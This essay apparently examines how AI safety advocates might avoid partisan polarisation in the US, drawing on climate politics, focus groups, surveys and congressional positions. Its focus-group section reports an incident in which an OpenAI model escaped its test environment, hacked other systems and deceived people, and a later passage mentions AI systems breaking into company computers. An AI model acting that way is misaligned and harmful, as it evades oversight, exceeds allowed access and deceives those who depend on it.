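AI campaigners have already worked with both sides. Leicht writes in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn channelled public opposition to a proposed ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected in 2025.

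An alliance that broad may be better at blocking laws than at passing them. In *The Flood* (2026), Leicht describes a draft bill from the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. The bill would have applied a version of the strictest state rules on advanced AI nationwide, but overridden many other state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that did not mention the bill's safety rules. Leicht, who liked the draft, argues that the group's allies in unions and child-safety campaigns would never have accepted such a trade. He wants separate safety organisations for different political camps, so that each can argue its own case and strike its own bargains.

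### Unrelated causes

Heninger also warns against "mission creep", in which a group adopts its allies' positions on other subjects. Some people in the AI safety movement go further and want its members to avoid commenting publicly on any unrelated politics. They compare a campaigner who does so to an astronomer who has found an asteroid heading for Earth but keeps posting about housing policy, which would make people wonder how serious the asteroid was.

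These proposals are based on the premise that Republicans came to see climate action as part of a package of left-wing causes. Politicians sometimes encouraged this view. Timothy Wirth, a Democratic senator from Colorado, said that supporters of energy conservation should "try to ride the global warming issue", because saving energy was right even if the theory was wrong. A Republican who heard that could reasonably suspect that the warnings served another purpose.

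Environmental organisations now embrace social justice, but Heninger concedes that it is unclear how far they did so when the parties began to divide. This mission creep may have been as much a result of partisanship as a cause.

Staying silent on other subjects also makes it harder for AI safety groups to ally with unions and parents' groups, which have members and influence that the safety groups lack. The 2023 essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* instead recommends a "big tent" that treats everything from misinformation to extinction as one problem. People also disagree about which subjects are unrelated to AI risk. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe by concentrating power in a few hands can't easily treat inequality as a separate issue.

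A fairly cheap experiment could test the proposal. All participants would read the same warning about AI, and a randomly chosen half would also see the speaker's posts about immigration or housing.

### Speakers each side trusts

In May 2026 Dean Ball, a former adviser in Trump's White House, and Ben Buchanan, who held a similar post under Biden, published a joint article calling for tighter export controls on AI chips and mandatory safety audits. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), they asked the left and the right not to fight over catastrophic risk. People behind such efforts hope that Republicans will listen to other Republicans, as they did in some of the climate experiments.

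Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports the closest test on AI, which compared warnings from company leaders with a real event. Focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In late July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, even though Musk had campaigned for Trump in 2024.

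In August, Engagious replaced the three men with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of this incident, which involved the AI company Hugging Face. Conservatives had dismissed the catastrophic risks as conjecture but now found them plausible, and Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect".

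The summary gives no scores or numbers of participants. Engagious also changed other parts of the script at the same time, such as adding an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, which may have disarmed some listeners, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the incident. The script didn't include a warning from a conservative politician or pastor, so the proposal itself remains untested on AI. Even if it works, a trusted speaker would have to compete with Trump, whom Republican voters hear far more often.

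### Remedies that don't all require a larger state

If people doubt a danger because they dislike the remedy, as the experiments on solution aversion suggest, campaigners could offer conservatives remedies they like better. The focus groups give this some support. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and distrusted bureaucracy, but they were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation". These measures included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting, a "kill switch" and export controls on chips.

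Most of these measures give the government new powers. The conservatives may have objected less to state power than to an open-ended promise to expand it. People in the July groups also supported the measures whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. Similarly, Republicans in southeast Florida supported protection from rising seas without agreeing on why the seas were rising.

Lundgren and Tallberg expected people on the left to prefer government regulation over company self-regulation more strongly than people on the right would, but found only modest differences. Most of their respondents lived outside the United States, so this is weak evidence about Republicans, but it gives no sign that people on the right everywhere dislike government regulation of AI.

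The main objection is that a remedy chosen for its appeal may not work. For example, making companies pay for the harm they cause may appeal to people who distrust regulators, because it relies more on courts. But suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 percent risk of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, while the company's expected loss is only $10 billion, because it can't lose more than it is worth. Liability alone would therefore give the company too little reason to be careful, and it couldn't be enforced after human extinction.

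### Concrete harms before extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should start with harms people can already picture. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. They concede that they have no direct evidence that these tendencies affect responses to AI risk.

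In October 2025 they tested 18 messages in a survey of 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition.

Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children also did well, and more consistently. Messages about extinction came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, although they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Conservatives may therefore be more open to a warning of catastrophe when it sounds like a matter of national security.

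This method ranks messages against one another, so one must come last even if all are persuasive. It also relies on people's predictions of what would move them. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own jobs as a reason for political action. The survey also took place eleven months before the warnings of September 2026, and those warnings may have made extinction seem less remote.

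Warnings of extinction change some people's views. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three preregistered experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. In two of the experiments, participants rated AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, and the headlines about catastrophic risks raised these ratings by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

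Critics of such warnings say they distract from harms like bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this. In one experiment, people who read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the effect did not recur in a later experiment with 4,800 people. Campaigners may be able to use both kinds of warning. Engagious recommends starting with current problems, then describing a real incident, and then turning to catastrophe.

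The history of environmentalism gives less support to starting with everyday harms than advocates of that approach suppose. Trippenbach and colleagues note that concerns as different as air quality and biodiversity grew into one durable agenda, and Heninger thinks environmentalism crossed party lines more easily when it dealt with local problems. But voters later divided by party over air and water pollution, and they already differ over whether AI will cost jobs, so concrete harms can become partisan too.

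Leicht raises a different objection. People who join a movement because of jobs, the environment or anger at technology companies will want policies on those subjects, and its leaders can't easily redirect them. A road-safety campaign can switch from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths, but there is no similar way to measure how far the risk of extinction has fallen. Leicht prefers narrow groups that each represent one constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

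Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a campaign about everyday harms could achieve nothing beyond parental controls for chatbots. They hope it would lead to safety testing and outside audits that also help prevent catastrophes. But checking whether a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice doesn't show whether a model would escape its test environment. A regulator that can require the first kind of test could later require the second, if it had the staff and the legal authority.

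### Institutions built early

*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* takes its main lesson from the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Organisations that had spent years studying climate policy and getting to know politicians supplied many of the law's well-crafted details. The essay therefore advises people worried about AI to build such organisations before they agree on what to ask for.

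The act's later history weakens the example. No Republican voted for it, and in 2025 a Republican Congress ended or cut back many of its clean-energy tax credits. The organisations that had been ready when Democrats had the votes could not protect the whole law from that Congress.

A government body can also survive but change direction, and one that few voters have heard of is easy to redirect. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, the institute's mission moved from advancing the science of AI safety towards enhancing American innovation.

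The chance to build before AI becomes prominent has also largely passed. Leicht still thinks the work is somewhat urgent, because employees of AI companies expect to become very rich when the companies sell shares to the public, and many may spend the money on politics. He warns that if only a few organisations can take the money, opponents will easily attack them.

### The case for accepting party conflict

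Some people think the movement worries too much about partisanship. A party that adopts a cause gives it staff, donors and voters, and can pass laws when it governs. Democrats alone passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 also passed without a Republican vote, and its main provisions survived a Republican attempt at repeal in 2017. Agreement between the parties on AI could take a long time, since their talks in the Senate had stalled by the end of September 2026.

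Avoiding conflict can also mean that nobody talks about the issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. In it, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent ranked AI among their top two issues. Leicht reports that the fight between rival super PACs led congressional leaders to encourage members not to take a stand on AI. A party that campaigned on the risk would at least make voters and politicians think about it.

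Climate policy has also advanced in many countries despite political division. Governments subsidised clean energy, and it became cheap enough to compete. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023. But according to the 2023 essay, safe AI will probably never have a similar commercial advantage over unsafe AI, so AI safety would depend on laws for longer.

Heninger argues that partisanship made environmentalism less effective. In 1990 more than 70 percent of each party wanted the government to spend more on the environment. Over the next two decades Republican support fell sharply, while Democratic support hardly changed. Congress passed most of the major environmental laws between the 1960s and the 1980s. It may have slowed down partly because it had already passed the obvious ones, but the reversals since then are harder to explain that way. The United States joined the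 Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year without regulation and a 0.1 percent risk with a strong law. Over ten years, the total risk is 9.6 percent without the law and 1 percent with it. If one party passes the law and the other repeals it, so that it applies for only five of the ten years, the total is 5.4 percent. If both parties instead keep a weaker law that only halves the yearly risk, the total is 4.9 percent. A partisan law is much better than none, but whether it beats a compromise depends on how long it lasts and how much weaker the compromise is.

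### How AI differs from climate change

The costs of action on AI would fall on different people than the costs of climate policy. Cutting emissions means replacing much of the world's energy system, and the advertisements against Kyoto could warn every driver about petrol prices. Tests and audits of AI models would cost far less, and a few large companies would pay for most of them. A long pause would affect more people, because investors and people who use AI at work would also lose something. Mild rules therefore seem easier to keep out of party conflict than climate policy was.

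Scientists have no measure of AI risk comparable to the planet's temperature. But an AI system breaking into another company's computers is a distinct event with an obvious culprit, whereas no single drought proves that the climate has changed. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that members of both parties proposed new rules after such incidents. Still, a run of incidents that did little damage could lead people to think that warnings about AI are exaggerated.

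AI companies are also more divided in their public warnings and campaign spending than oil companies were in the 1990s, so neither party can treat the whole industry as an ally or an enemy.

Rivalry with China makes agreement harder on AI than on climate. The planet warms slightly less even if only the United States cuts its emissions, but if only the United States stops developing dangerous AI, the danger may remain and China may gain a military advantage. In NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, Republicans often gave competition with China as a reason to support AI. Some conservative men in the focus groups also worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself. Yet most of them supported a binding international agreement, which would address that worry if each country could verify the other's compliance.

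Party cues were already forming in Congress before Trump's posts. In June 2026 NOTUS classified 256 members by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were generally positive about AI and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were generally critical, while fewer than 15 percent of either party took the opposite side. The categories were rough, since a member could count as positive for wanting more data centres. After the journalist asked members to check their classification, about a dozen Democrats moved out of the critical group, while Republicans raised few objections.

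Voters were less divided. In a poll by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), published in July, 84 percent of Republicans and 85 percent of Democrats saw at least some risk to society from AI. The question was broad, and such agreement may not last, since polls after 1997 showed agreement between the parties on climate fading.
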